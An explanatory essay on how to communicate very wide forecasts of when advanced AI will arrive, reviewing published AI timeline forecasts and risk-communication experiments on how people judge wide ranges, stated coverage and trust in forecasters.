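# Communicating forecasts with extremely wide uncertainty to the public and policymakers

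## What a very wide forecast says

Some forecasts of when an event will happen are so uncertain that the latest plausible date is at least ten times as far away as the earliest. Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence are a prominent current example, where one careful forecaster may allow for anything from three years to a century. The public and officials may conclude from such a wide range that the experts do not know or will not tell, feel reassured that it could take a century, or be alarmed that it could take only three years. Researchers in risk communication study how people understand statements about chance and danger, but most of their experiments on uncertain numbers have used much narrower ranges, in climate science, health and official statistics, so applying the results to AI dates involves some extrapolation.

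Judging whether a reader has misread a forecast requires knowing what the forecaster meant, which takes a little statistics.

### Distribution, interval and coverage

In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a very wide forecast for the arrival of transformative AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He loosely defined transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if its goals were not the ones its makers intended). His median date was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years.

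Those numbers summarize a probability distribution, which divides 100% of probability among the possible arrival dates. On a graph, the curve is higher over the years in which the forecaster thinks arrival is more likely, and the area under it up to a given year is the probability of arrival by then. An interval forecast reduces the curve to a lower and an upper value, and its coverage is the probability the forecaster gives to the outcome falling between them. An 80% interval usually leaves 10% on either side, so Ord gives a 10% chance to arrival within three years and a 10% chance to arrival more than a century from now, or never. A reader who sees only "3 to 100 years" could easily mistake those figures for a minimum and a maximum.

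An interval's coverage matters as much as its end points. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander put a 25% chance on AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at almost all cognitive tasks; Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.) The range from 2027 to 2045 is a 50% interval, so Alexander thinks the true date is as likely to fall outside it as inside. His range looks far narrower than Ord's century partly because of this choice of coverage and partly because the two forecasts really differ.

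For arrival times, a ratio is a more useful measure of width than a difference, because a ten-year delay would change most people's plans if the event were 3 years away but hardly anyone's if it were 90 years away. The width ratio is the upper end of the interval divided by the lower. Ord's forecast has a ratio of about 33, or one and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Here, an interval forecast counts as very wide if its ratio is ten or more. Forecasters who give such a forecast trade informativeness (how far it narrows down what will happen) for accuracy (how likely it is to contain what does happen). At the extreme, a forecast of "some time between now and the end of the universe" is almost certain to be right but useless.

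The ratio between the ends of the interval depends on the date from which one counts. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI developer. At the end of December 2025, Lifland put the 10th percentile (the date with 10% of the probability before it) at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. That is an interval of about 1.5 to 59 years, with a ratio near 40. Counted from the end of 2026, the same dates give an interval of half a year to 58 years, with a ratio above 100.

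### The peak, the middle and the tail

Lifland's forecast is lopsided as well as wide, with five years between the 10th percentile and the median and more than fifty between the median and the 90th. Nearly all forecasts of AI arrival are right-skewed, meaning they have an early peak and a long tail of late dates. Part of the reason is that an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but can be delayed indefinitely. The AI Futures Project adds that growth in computing power and the human research workforce is projected to slow over time, so if progress is slower than expected, the remaining probability spreads over many more years.

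In a skewed distribution, the most likely year (the mode) differs from the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. Ord's example is the early-2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The mode is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Reporting only the median, "four years", would leave out a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of a wait beyond twenty-five.

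Kokotajlo is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI development runs out of control within a few years. Alexander, who worked on it, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 in the title because it was still his modal year "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

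A third candidate for the single number is the result of running a forecasting model once with every assumption set to its median value. The AI Futures Project's forecasters work partly from a computer model, which they run many times with different assumptions about, for instance, how fast computing power will grow. They can take the median of those runs or use the single run instead. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the single-run result beside the modal year and the median date, and warns that it can differ significantly from the median of the runs. The group wrote the piece after news reports had compared one sort of number with another. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for expert-level AI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. A couple of months earlier, Kokotajlo's short answer had been "around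 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

The width of a forecast is harder to pin down than its median. Lifland's model put the 90th percentile for the automated coder at 2062, and he moved it to 2085 on his own judgement, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. The same judgement moved his median by less than two years. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he saw about a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050, a thinner tail than the one Ord reads off his curve. A second-hand figure circulating online gives Kokotajlo a much wider 80% interval, 2027 to 2195 as of January 2026, for superintelligence, a more demanding milestone. If that is right, the time remaining varies by about two orders of magnitude across the interval. In all these cases the far end rests on less evidence than the near end, so printing "2085" or "2195" as firmly as "2027" misrepresents how the forecaster arrived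 at it.

### One forecast, three honest numbers

It helps to have a single example with exact numbers. Take an event with a 10% chance of happening within 3 years and a 90% chance of happening within 100, and suppose that the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution. This means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar symmetrical bell curve. Two equations then fix the whole thing. If μ is the centre of the bell and σ its spread, the 10th percentile lies 1.28σ below the centre and the 90th lies 1.28σ above it:

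μ − 1.28σ = ln 3 and μ + 1.28σ = ln 100

The solution is μ ≈ 2.85 and σ ≈ 1.37, and the chance of arrival by any date follows.

| Years from now | Chance that the event has happened |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 25 | 61% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 90% |

Suppose an editor asks for one number. The mode is exp(μ − σ²), about 2.7 years. The median is exp(μ), about 17 years. The mean, the average of all possible waiting times weighted by their probability, is exp(μ + σ²/2), about 44 years. All three correctly summarise the same forecast, but the largest is about sixteen times the smallest, so a reader who saw them in three different newspapers would assume that three experts disagreed.

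The mode and the mean are both worse summaries than they sound. The most likely time of arrival is in about three years, but the chance of arrival in that particular year is only about 4%, and the chance of arrival by then is about 9%. The mean is 44 years, but there is a 75% chance that the event will happen sooner. More than half of the mean comes from the 10% of cases in which the wait exceeds a century, so it depends mostly on the tail, the part of the forecast that the forecaster knows least about. If the forecaster gives any probability to "never", the mean is infinite. The median avoids this problem, but it doesn't show the spread either.

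Even the location of the peak depends on the scale of the graph's horizontal axis. On an ordinary axis, where equal distances represent equal numbers of years, the curve rises steeply to a peak at 2.7 years and trails off to the right. On a log axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1 to 10 years takes as much room as 10 to 100. With probability still shown as area, the same forecast becomes a symmetrical bell curve that peaks at 17 years.

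The curve is an illustrative lognormal with the same end points as Ord's forecast. Its median is 17 years away, while Ord's median of 2038 was about 12 years away when he gave it, so his distribution puts more weight on earlier dates. The two are close at short range, with Ord giving transformative AI about a one in five chance within five years, compared with 18% on the curve.

### Where the width comes from

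Ord's century-wide range reflects one person's uncertainty. The width of a group's range also reflects disagreement between its members, which is easy to confuse with each member's own uncertainty. A wide combined range can come from ten forecasters who each feel sure of a different decade, one of whom may be nearly right, or from ten who all share the same broad doubt.

Disagreement among forecasters is hard to separate from each forecaster's own uncertainty, because forecasters read one another. Ord argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people gives each of them a reason to hold a broad distribution, since a colleague may understand the matter better. A forecaster who accepts this argument will widen their own forecast because others disagree.

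The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected forecasts in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth distribution to each person's three points and then averaged the distributions, so the published curve combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. It gives a 10% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The graph also shows a 95% confidence band around the average, which is narrower than in the previous year's survey. Grace and colleagues point out that the band narrowed only because more people responded, which made the average more certain while individual forecasts stayed as scattered as before.

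These results are now dated. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, notes that in 2022 the surveyed researchers did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. But the survey is still the best demonstration that the definition of the event can also widen a forecast, independently of what anyone believes about AI. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The answers should be close, because occupations are more or less bundles of tasks, but the 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though they observe that the two sets of questions also had different preambles.

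The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and half gave the chance that it would happen by certain fixed years. For the tasks question, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

Later surveys have used more precise wording. One is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, run in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five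 times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it does happen, experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

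The "if" is easy to lose. One heading in the institute's own summary has most experts expecting AGI before 2100 "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Multiply by the 80%, however, and the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, which pushes the unconditional median to somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough, since the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same experts.)

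| Forecast | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026, in Forethought | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025, in AI Futures Project | Replaces a leading developer's coding staff | 2032 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, February 2026, in 80,000 Hours | Four-part test, including robotics | 2033 |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | Can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
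| Ord, March 2026, in Forethought | Could take over the world if misaligned; doubles the rate of progress | 2038 |
| AI researchers, 2023, in Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026, in Forecasting Research Institute | Outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023, in Grace and colleagues | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |

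The forecasts in the last column span nearly ninety years, partly because they are about different events, so the column alone overstates how much experts disagree. But forecasts of the same event also differ. Three groups in the 80,000 Hours review forecast the same four-part version of AGI. Their dates for a 25% chance were 2029 for Metaculus in February 2026, about 2029 for the specialist forecasting team Samotsvety in 2023, and 2048 for 33 superforecasters in 2022. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released, so part of even this gap comes from when people answered. Communicators can remove the width that comes from definitions by wording the question better, but doubt and disagreement will remain.

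### Evasion, reassurance and alarm as testable readings

Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's curve to a clever policymaker, who finally replies that the experts have "no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks this is a fairly good summary, though it undersells the forecast. So a reader who concludes that nobody knows the date has understood something true. A reader who finds the forecast evasive goes further and believes that the forecaster is hiding a view or has nothing to offer. In a survey, this belief would show up less in readers' date estimates than in their ratings of the forecaster, whom they would rate as less honest or competent than one who gave a narrower range. Another sign would be that people who had read "3 to 100 years" gave the same estimates as people who had read nothing, which would mean they had ignored the forecast.

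An experiment could test whether the illustrative forecast reassures or alarms readers by asking them for the chance of arrival within five years, which the forecaster puts at 18%. Answers clustered around 2%, or a tendency to remember the forecast as "about a hundred years", would indicate reassurance, while answers around 60%, or a memory of "three years", would indicate alarm. But readers who have seen only the interval cannot work out the 18%. An 80% interval of 3 to 100 years implies only that the chance within five years is between 10% and 90%, so an answer of 2% contradicts the forecast but an answer of 60% does not. To show that readers are excessively alarmed, an experimenter must either give them more of the probability distribution or compare them with readers of a narrow range that has the same median.

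Questions about policy are a poorer test of how readers understood the forecast. A reader who wants the government to prepare now may have fixated on the three years, or may have understood that 18% within five years is a serious risk. Readers can also have more than one reaction, such as distrusting the forecaster and still being frightened by the lower number. A study that asks only about trust, or only about dates, will miss this combination.

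## Why a wide range can sound like ignorance or evasion

Readers expect an answer to a question to be useful, and a very wide range, such as "3 to 100 years", seems to give them almost no information. They may therefore suspect that the forecaster is ignorant, and so not competent to answer, or is dishonestly evading the question.

### What people give up for a narrower answer

People will give up a good deal of accuracy for a more informative answer, as Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster showed in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995). In one of their studies, participants saw two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". After learning that the true number was 159, 90 per cent said that 140–150 was the better estimate, even though only the wider range contained the true number.

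The same preference can affect whom people want to hear from again. In Yaniv and Foster's *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), participants imagined being a senator who asks two aides for quick estimates, then said which aide they would rather consult in future. In one pair, the aides estimated federal spending on education at $20–40 billion and $18–20 billion, when the true figure was $22.5 billion. Over many such pairs, a score that penalised both error and width predicted participants' choices.

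Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, define the error part of the score as follows:

normalised error = (t − m) / g

Here t is the true answer, m is the forecaster's best estimate (or the interval's midpoint, if they gave none) and g is the width of the interval. Dividing by the width makes a miss count for more when the forecaster claimed to be precise. Guesses of 120–140 and 130–132 countries have almost the same midpoint, but the first missed the truth by about one and a half widths and the second by 14. If m is the midpoint, the interval contains the truth whenever the normalised error is between −0.5 and 0.5.

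Widening an interval lowers the normalised error but also makes the estimate less informative, so the model adds a penalty that grows with width. A natural logarithm is a convenient illustration of such a penalty, because then only the ratio between two widths matters:

total penalty = |t − m| / g + α ln g

The weight α measures how much the reader cares about informativeness. With this version of the penalty, anyone who preferred "140–150" in the United Nations example must have an α above about 0.4. The table uses an α of 1 and compares the 3-to-100-year forecast with a narrower one of 8 to 15 years.

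| Event arrives after | Normalised error, 3–100 | Normalised error, 8–15 | Total penalty, 3–100 | Total penalty, 8–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.48 | 0.93 | 5.05 | 2.87 |
| 12 years | 0.41 | 0.07 | 4.98 | 2.02 |
| 20 years | 0.32 | 1.21 | 4.90 | 3.16 |
| 40 years | 0.12 | 4.07 | 4.69 | 6.02 |
| 90 years | 0.40 | 11.21 | 4.97 | 13.16 |

The narrow forecast has the lower penalty for any arrival within about 31 years, including many dates outside its range. If α is 0.5, that limit falls to about 23 years. If the true probabilities follow the illustrative curve of the previous section, with its median of 17 years, the event has only a 17% chance of arriving between years 8 and 15, against 80% for years 3 to 100. Yet the narrow forecast would get the better score 67% of the time with the higher α and 58% with the lower. A forecaster who wanted only to please this sort of reader would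 therefore give the narrow range, even though it would be wrong about five times out of six.

This calculation extends a model of how people judge trivia estimates to a forecast about the distant future. In one respect, it probably overstates how favorably readers would judge the wide forecast, because it assumes that they already know the outcome. Yaniv and Foster point out that people can judge how informative an estimate is as soon as they hear it, but learn whether it was accurate only later, which could be decades later for AI arrival dates.

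The midpoint also misrepresents a skewed forecast. For a range of 3 to 100 years, the midpoint is 51.5 years, three times the median. If the event happens after 12 years, using the median instead of the midpoint as the best estimate reduces the normalised error from 0.41 to 0.05. The total penalty hardly changes, though, because most of it comes from the width of the range.

Readers may also find a properly wide range odd because they rarely see one. In the 1997 experiments, 43 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure contained the right answer. Only 43% of the ranges did, and the median student would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. For comparison, 3 to 100 years is about 14 times as wide as 8 to 15. When Yaniv and Foster showed classes the effect of such a correction, students often objected that the resulting estimates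 would be worthless.

It is less clear that people give narrow ranges out of consideration for the listener. *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation* (Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler, 2016) reports that other researchers changed the purpose for which the recipient wanted the estimate, but this did not reduce people's tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. In the paper's own study of 49 people, those who most disliked leaving a question open tended to give narrower ranges. A narrow range may therefore reflect a person's temperament as much as their knowledge.

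### How listeners explain an answer that says too little

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation is normally cooperative, so listeners assume that speakers follow certain maxims. The maxim of Quantity is to be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires, and a very wide range appears to break it. The maxim of Quality is to avoid saying what one believes to be false or lacks adequate evidence for. When an answer isn't informative enough, listeners look for an explanation.

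One explanation Grice lists is a clash, in which the speaker could be more informative only by going beyond the evidence. An honest forecaster who says "3 to 100 years" is in this position, and a listener who recognizes this concludes that the forecaster doesn't know the date. The speaker may instead opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"), or may quietly violate the maxim and mislead listeners. A listener who suspects a quiet violation thinks the forecaster is being evasive.

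Listeners can't tell from the words "3 to 100 years" which explanation is right, so they have to rely on what they believe about the forecaster, above all whether an expert could know the date and whether this expert has a reason to keep quiet. One possible reason is self-protection. The linguist Joanna Channell described vagueness as a "safeguard against being later shown to be wrong", and a range this wide protects the forecaster well because it would be proved wrong only if the event happened within three years or still hadn't happened after a century.

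In *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020) give an example close to this forecast. "There were between 2 and 97 guests at the party" has a precise meaning, but a speaker who knows very little can say it truthfully. "About 45 guests" is vaguer, yet it suggests a speaker who knows more. They argue that a speaker who says "around 30" also conveys that numbers near 30 seem most likely to them, whereas one who says "between 20 and 40" gives no sign that any number in the range is more likely than another. Their evidence is linguistic intuition and a mathematical model of how listeners interpret such phrases.

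Readers who suspect that a forecaster knows more than "3 to 100 years" may be right. The bare interval omits how the forecaster spreads the probability within it, so by Grice's standard it conveys less than the forecaster knows, though the forecaster may have meant only to be careful. Kokotajlo's "around 2030" shows where the probability is concentrated, but "around" suggests values spread evenly on both sides, which hides the long tail of late dates.

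### Two teams of climate scientists

The most direct evidence that people take a wide range as a sign of ignorance comes from studies of climate forecasts. *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments with 1,028 people, most of them students in Britain and Norway or paid online workers in the United States. In the first five, participants compared forecasts of temperature or sea-level rise by two imaginary teams of climate scientists. For example, one team said that temperature would increase by between 1.1 and 6.4°C by the end of the century, and the other said between 2.2 and 5.4°C. The wide forecast is at least as likely to be correct, because its range includes all of the narrow one.

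The researchers varied the question. Some participants said which forecast "conveys more certainty" or "conveys more uncertainty", which draws attention to how much the scientists seem to know. Others said which was more likely, or more certain, to be correct, which draws attention to the chance of a hit. (In the first experiment, the same people answered both kinds of question on different days.)

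When asked what the forecast conveyed, most people associated the wide range with uncertainty and the narrow one with certainty. Asking which range was more certain to be correct moved many of them towards the logical answer, the wide range, but only about 40% chose it. About 25% chose the narrow range, and most of the rest said the two were equal. Across both kinds of question, in the four experiments that offered a third option, 45% of answers treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide.

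The 40% figure somewhat overstates the confusion because it depends on the "equal" option. When Løhre and colleagues removed that option in their fourth experiment, a majority chose the wide range as more certain to be correct. Some people who had called the forecasts equal may have had a weak sense of the right answer. The 25% who chose the narrow range are harder to account for, unless they took "certain" to describe the scientists regardless of the question's wording.

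Løhre and colleagues also tried giving a reason for the wide ranges. In the first two experiments, they told some participants that the figures covered temperatures "in different countries" or sea levels "in different parts of the world", so a wide range could reflect real variation. This explanation made no detectable difference. Explaining why nobody can yet know a date might work better, but these experiments did not test that.

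In the sixth experiment, 105 students at the University of Oslo read two explanations of what a wider range means in a forecast of sea-level rise in the Oslo fjord. One said that a wider range makes the outcome less certain, and the other that it makes the forecast more certain to be correct. (Half the students read equivalent statements about a narrower range.) They rated how intuitive, natural, appealing, logical and complicated each explanation was on seven-point scales. The students modestly favored the view that width means uncertainty, by an average of 0.42 points, and this preference was no weaker among those who were better with numbers. Both explanations are true, but a reader who wants to know how much the world will warm has good reason to care more about how uncertain the outcome is.

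These results are mostly about whether a wide range makes forecasters seem ignorant. In the third experiment, participants also compared the teams on trustworthiness, knowledge, quality of models and competence, using a scale from 1 (definitely the wide team) to 5 (definitely the narrow team), with 3 meaning no difference. The average slightly favoured the narrow team, at 3.50 after questions about what the forecast conveyed and 3.29 after questions about correctness. In the fourth experiment, people again credited the narrow team with more expertise. They also found its forecast easier to process, which may have been part of its appeal.

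Applying these findings to AI dates is a large extrapolation. The wide temperature range is only about 1.7 times as wide as the narrower one it was compared with, and its upper end is 5.8 times its lower end, against 33 times for a range of 3 to 100 years. The penalty for width might keep growing as ranges get wider, or it might level off once a reader has decided that the experts don't know.

### Stating how sure the forecaster is

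Participants in those experiments saw the end points of each range but not the probability that it contained the true value. They could not tell whether the team with the narrower range had better evidence or had merely chosen to report a range less likely to contain the true value. Two experiments in Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), *The boundary effect*, suggest how much that matters.

In one study, 250 Americans read two geologists' forecasts of how far lava would flow from a volcano. Geologist A predicted 25 to 35 km and Geologist B predicted 5 to 55 km. B's range has a width ratio of 11, so it just counts as a very wide forecast, although it is in kilometres instead of years. Asked which geologist was more certain, 88.0% chose A, and 87.2% thought A used more advanced prediction models. Half the participants also read that both geologists considered 30 km the most likely distance, but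 this hardly changed the answers. Because 30 km was the midpoint of both ranges, readers learned little from being told it. They would learn more from the median of a skewed AI forecast, which isn't at the midpoint of the range.

The other experiment was about a flood, and this time the geologists stated how likely their ranges were to be right. A predicted "with 50% probability" that the water would extend 4–7 km, and B predicted "with 90% probability" that it would extend 2–9 km. Now 86.6% of the 248 participants thought B, who gave the wider range, was more certain. The two forecasts could easily have come from the same probability distribution.

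The result is partly unsurprising, because participants could answer by picking the larger percentage. The question about prediction models is more informative, since neither percentage answers it directly. On that question, support for the geologist with the wide range rose from about 13% in the volcano experiment to 58.3% in the flood experiment. The hazard and the widths changed along with the coverage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. Still, a shift that large suggests that when a range is given without its coverage, much of the apparent ignorance comes from that omission.

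For an AI forecast, this would mean saying "an 80% chance of arrival between 3 and 100 years from now". A second forecaster with the same beliefs who preferred a narrow range would have to say "a 17% chance of arrival between 8 and 15 years from now", which sounds much less impressive. A rival who says "I'm 90% sure it will be 8 to 15 years" is harder to compete with. Teigen and colleagues always gave the narrow range the lower probability, so they did not test how a wide forecast fares against one that is both narrow and confident. Yaniv and Foster's students gave "95%" ranges that were right less than half the time, which suggests that such rivals are common.

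Participants in the flood experiment also learned how far the water went, which was always outside A's range and either inside B's or exactly on its edge. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), they gave B's forecast an average of 6.06 and A's 3.17, although A had claimed only a 50% chance of being right. These ratings can be reconciled with the finding that 90% of people preferred the narrow, wrong estimate of United Nations membership, because Yaniv and Foster asked which estimate was better, while Teigen and colleagues asked how correct each one was. People can consistently regard a wide forecast as correct and still wish they had heard the narrow one. Teigen and colleagues also point out that the narrow estimates in the earlier work had only just missed, while the wide ones were quite misleading.

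Another of Teigen and colleagues' experiments compared a range with a single number. A hydrologist told a newspaper that a Norwegian lake would "most likely" rise by 40 cm, and a colleague said 20–60 cm. Of 180 students, 59.4% considered the hydrologist with the single number more certain and 20.0% the one with the range. The students rated expertise and trust only after they knew the outcome, and overall they rated neither hydrologist higher. Ratings of the hydrologist with the single number depended on how close it had been, while ratings of the other stayed about the same wherever in the range the water level ended up. So sounding less certain need not damage a forecaster's standing once the outcome is known, but this offers little reassurance to someone forecasting an event that may be a century away.

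### When readers expect a range

Investors are used to seeing forecasts as ranges. In *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011) analysed eleven years of company earnings forecasts and found that firms with more uncertain earnings were more likely to give a range. They argue that investors first consider whether a single figure or a range suits the subject, following a "congruence principle" that a statement should be about as precise as knowledge of the subject allows. On this view, a range can seem more natural than a falsely precise single figure when the question is uncertain.

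This qualifies the climate results, but it doesn't show that wider is better. Løhre and colleagues cite the same paper among studies in which people preferred precise statements. A moderately vague earnings forecast still gives an investor some information about what a share is worth, but a forecast of "somewhere between a large loss and a record profit" would be useless even if it matched the uncertainty. The study is also about attitudes to precision, so it is direct evidence on whether a range seems appropriate or uninformative, but only indirect evidence on whether the company seems to be hiding something.

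The congruence principle suggests that readers will react differently to the same AI forecast depending on what they think experts can know. Someone who thinks the arrival date is unknowable may find "3 to 100 years" reasonable and distrust anyone who names a year. Someone who assumes that the people building AI must have a schedule may take the same range as a refusal to answer. Existing research offers communicators little basis for estimating how many readers are in each group.

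### Suspicion of a hidden view

These studies provide much less evidence that people see a wide range as evasion than that they see it as ignorance. None of the experiments reported a separate measure of whether people thought the forecaster was holding something back. Løhre and colleagues asked which team seemed more trustworthy but averaged the answers with three ratings of knowledge and competence. Teigen and colleagues combined trust with expertise because the two ratings were closely correlated (0.80 for one hydrologist and 0.72 for the other). Their trust question was also about future flood forecasts, and a reader might not trust those from an honest hydrologist who isn't much good. The senator in Yaniv and Foster's study could likewise drop an aide for being useless without thinking the aide dishonest.

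Ratings of competence and honesty may have gone together partly because nobody in the stories had a motive to mislead. A hydrologist, for example, had nothing to gain by concealing how far a lake would rise. But a reader may think that an AI company's employee would play down an early date to avoid regulation, or play it up to attract investment. Grice's reasoning implies that such a reader will more readily interpret a wide range as evasion. If so, experiments with disinterested experts understate the problem for AI forecasters.

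A direct test would give all participants the same range and coverage but vary the forecaster's employer. Participants would then rate separately how much the forecaster knows about the date and how much of that knowledge the forecaster has shared. Low ratings for knowledge would indicate apparent ignorance, while high ratings for knowledge with low ratings for sharing would indicate apparent evasion. Stating the coverage might reduce apparent ignorance but not apparent evasion, since a reader who suspects a hidden view has no particular reason to believe the stated 80%.

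## Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A reader can lose trust in a forecast without losing trust in the forecaster. A reader who hears that a forecaster's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and then that the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now, should rely less on 2038. The forecaster loses the reader's trust only if the reader also decides that the forecaster is incompetent or dishonest. Several experiments therefore measure separately how reliable participants find a number and how trustworthy they find the people behind it.

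### Adding a range to an estimate

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group saw the estimate and a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

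On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Trust in the report's writers averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively. The range gave readers more information about the uncertainty than the sentence did, and it reduced trust less.

The same pattern appears when van der Bles and colleagues combine their four online experiments. They measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual answers vary (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium). The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and trust in the source by 0.03, too little to distinguish from zero. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. One explanation the researchers offer is that a range is fairly precise, so readers are less inclined to take it as a sign of incompetence.

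The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019, using an article that reported a rise in unemployment from 3.8% to 3.9%. One version added "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers of that version thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as other readers did. This is reassuring but a little odd, because the range includes 3.8%, so unemployment might not have risen. Perhaps few readers realized this. The 1,531 participants had chosen to click through to a survey, and nearly three-quarters were men.

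*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw "range between 10% and 34%". The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced it. A vague sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the people who produced it by 0.12 points.

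All these numbers describe the past or present, which someone could in principle have measured better. Readers might be more or less forgiving of uncertainty about the future. In a second study, of 2,309 British adults, Kerr and colleagues tested both the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths and a forecast for the following week (591 a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081). Adding a range made no significant difference to trust in either number or its source. But a week is a very short horizon, and the evidence on forecasts is mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment by Kreps and Kriner (2020) in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

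### Readers who react in opposite ways

An average effect near zero can mean that a range changed nobody's trust, or that some readers gained trust while others lost it. Johnson and Slovic found evidence for the second possibility in their 1995 experiments on environmental health risks, where a range made a government agency seem more honest to many people but also less expert.

Later results were less favorable. Van der Bles and colleagues' earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), describes a follow-up in which about 40% of participants did not think the government was telling the truth. Across this group of studies, between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. These figures come closer to measuring whether people see a range as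 evasive than the studies of geologists and climate teams do, partly because people can easily imagine why a government would play down a chemical hazard. People may be similarly suspicious of an AI company that forecasts its own progress.

Whether admitting uncertainty raises or lowers trust could depend on the reader's prior beliefs. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked about 600 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Participants then read either that the vaccines were linked to a form of facial paralysis or that they were not, with or without a statement that the evidence was uncertain. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust among people whose beliefs the evidence supported and raised it among those whose beliefs it contradicted. A second experiment, with 1,001 people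 and evidence about extreme weather, gave the same result.

If this result extends to AI, someone who dismisses talk of AGI by 2030 as hype would think better of a forecaster who conceded that it might take a century, while someone who already expects AGI by 2030 would think worse of that forecaster. But Dries and colleagues tested verbal statements of uncertainty, which tend to affect trust more than ranges do. Van der Bles and colleagues looked for a similar split over immigration figures and found none, perhaps because the article they showed participants was not controversial enough.

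### When the uncertainty has no bounds

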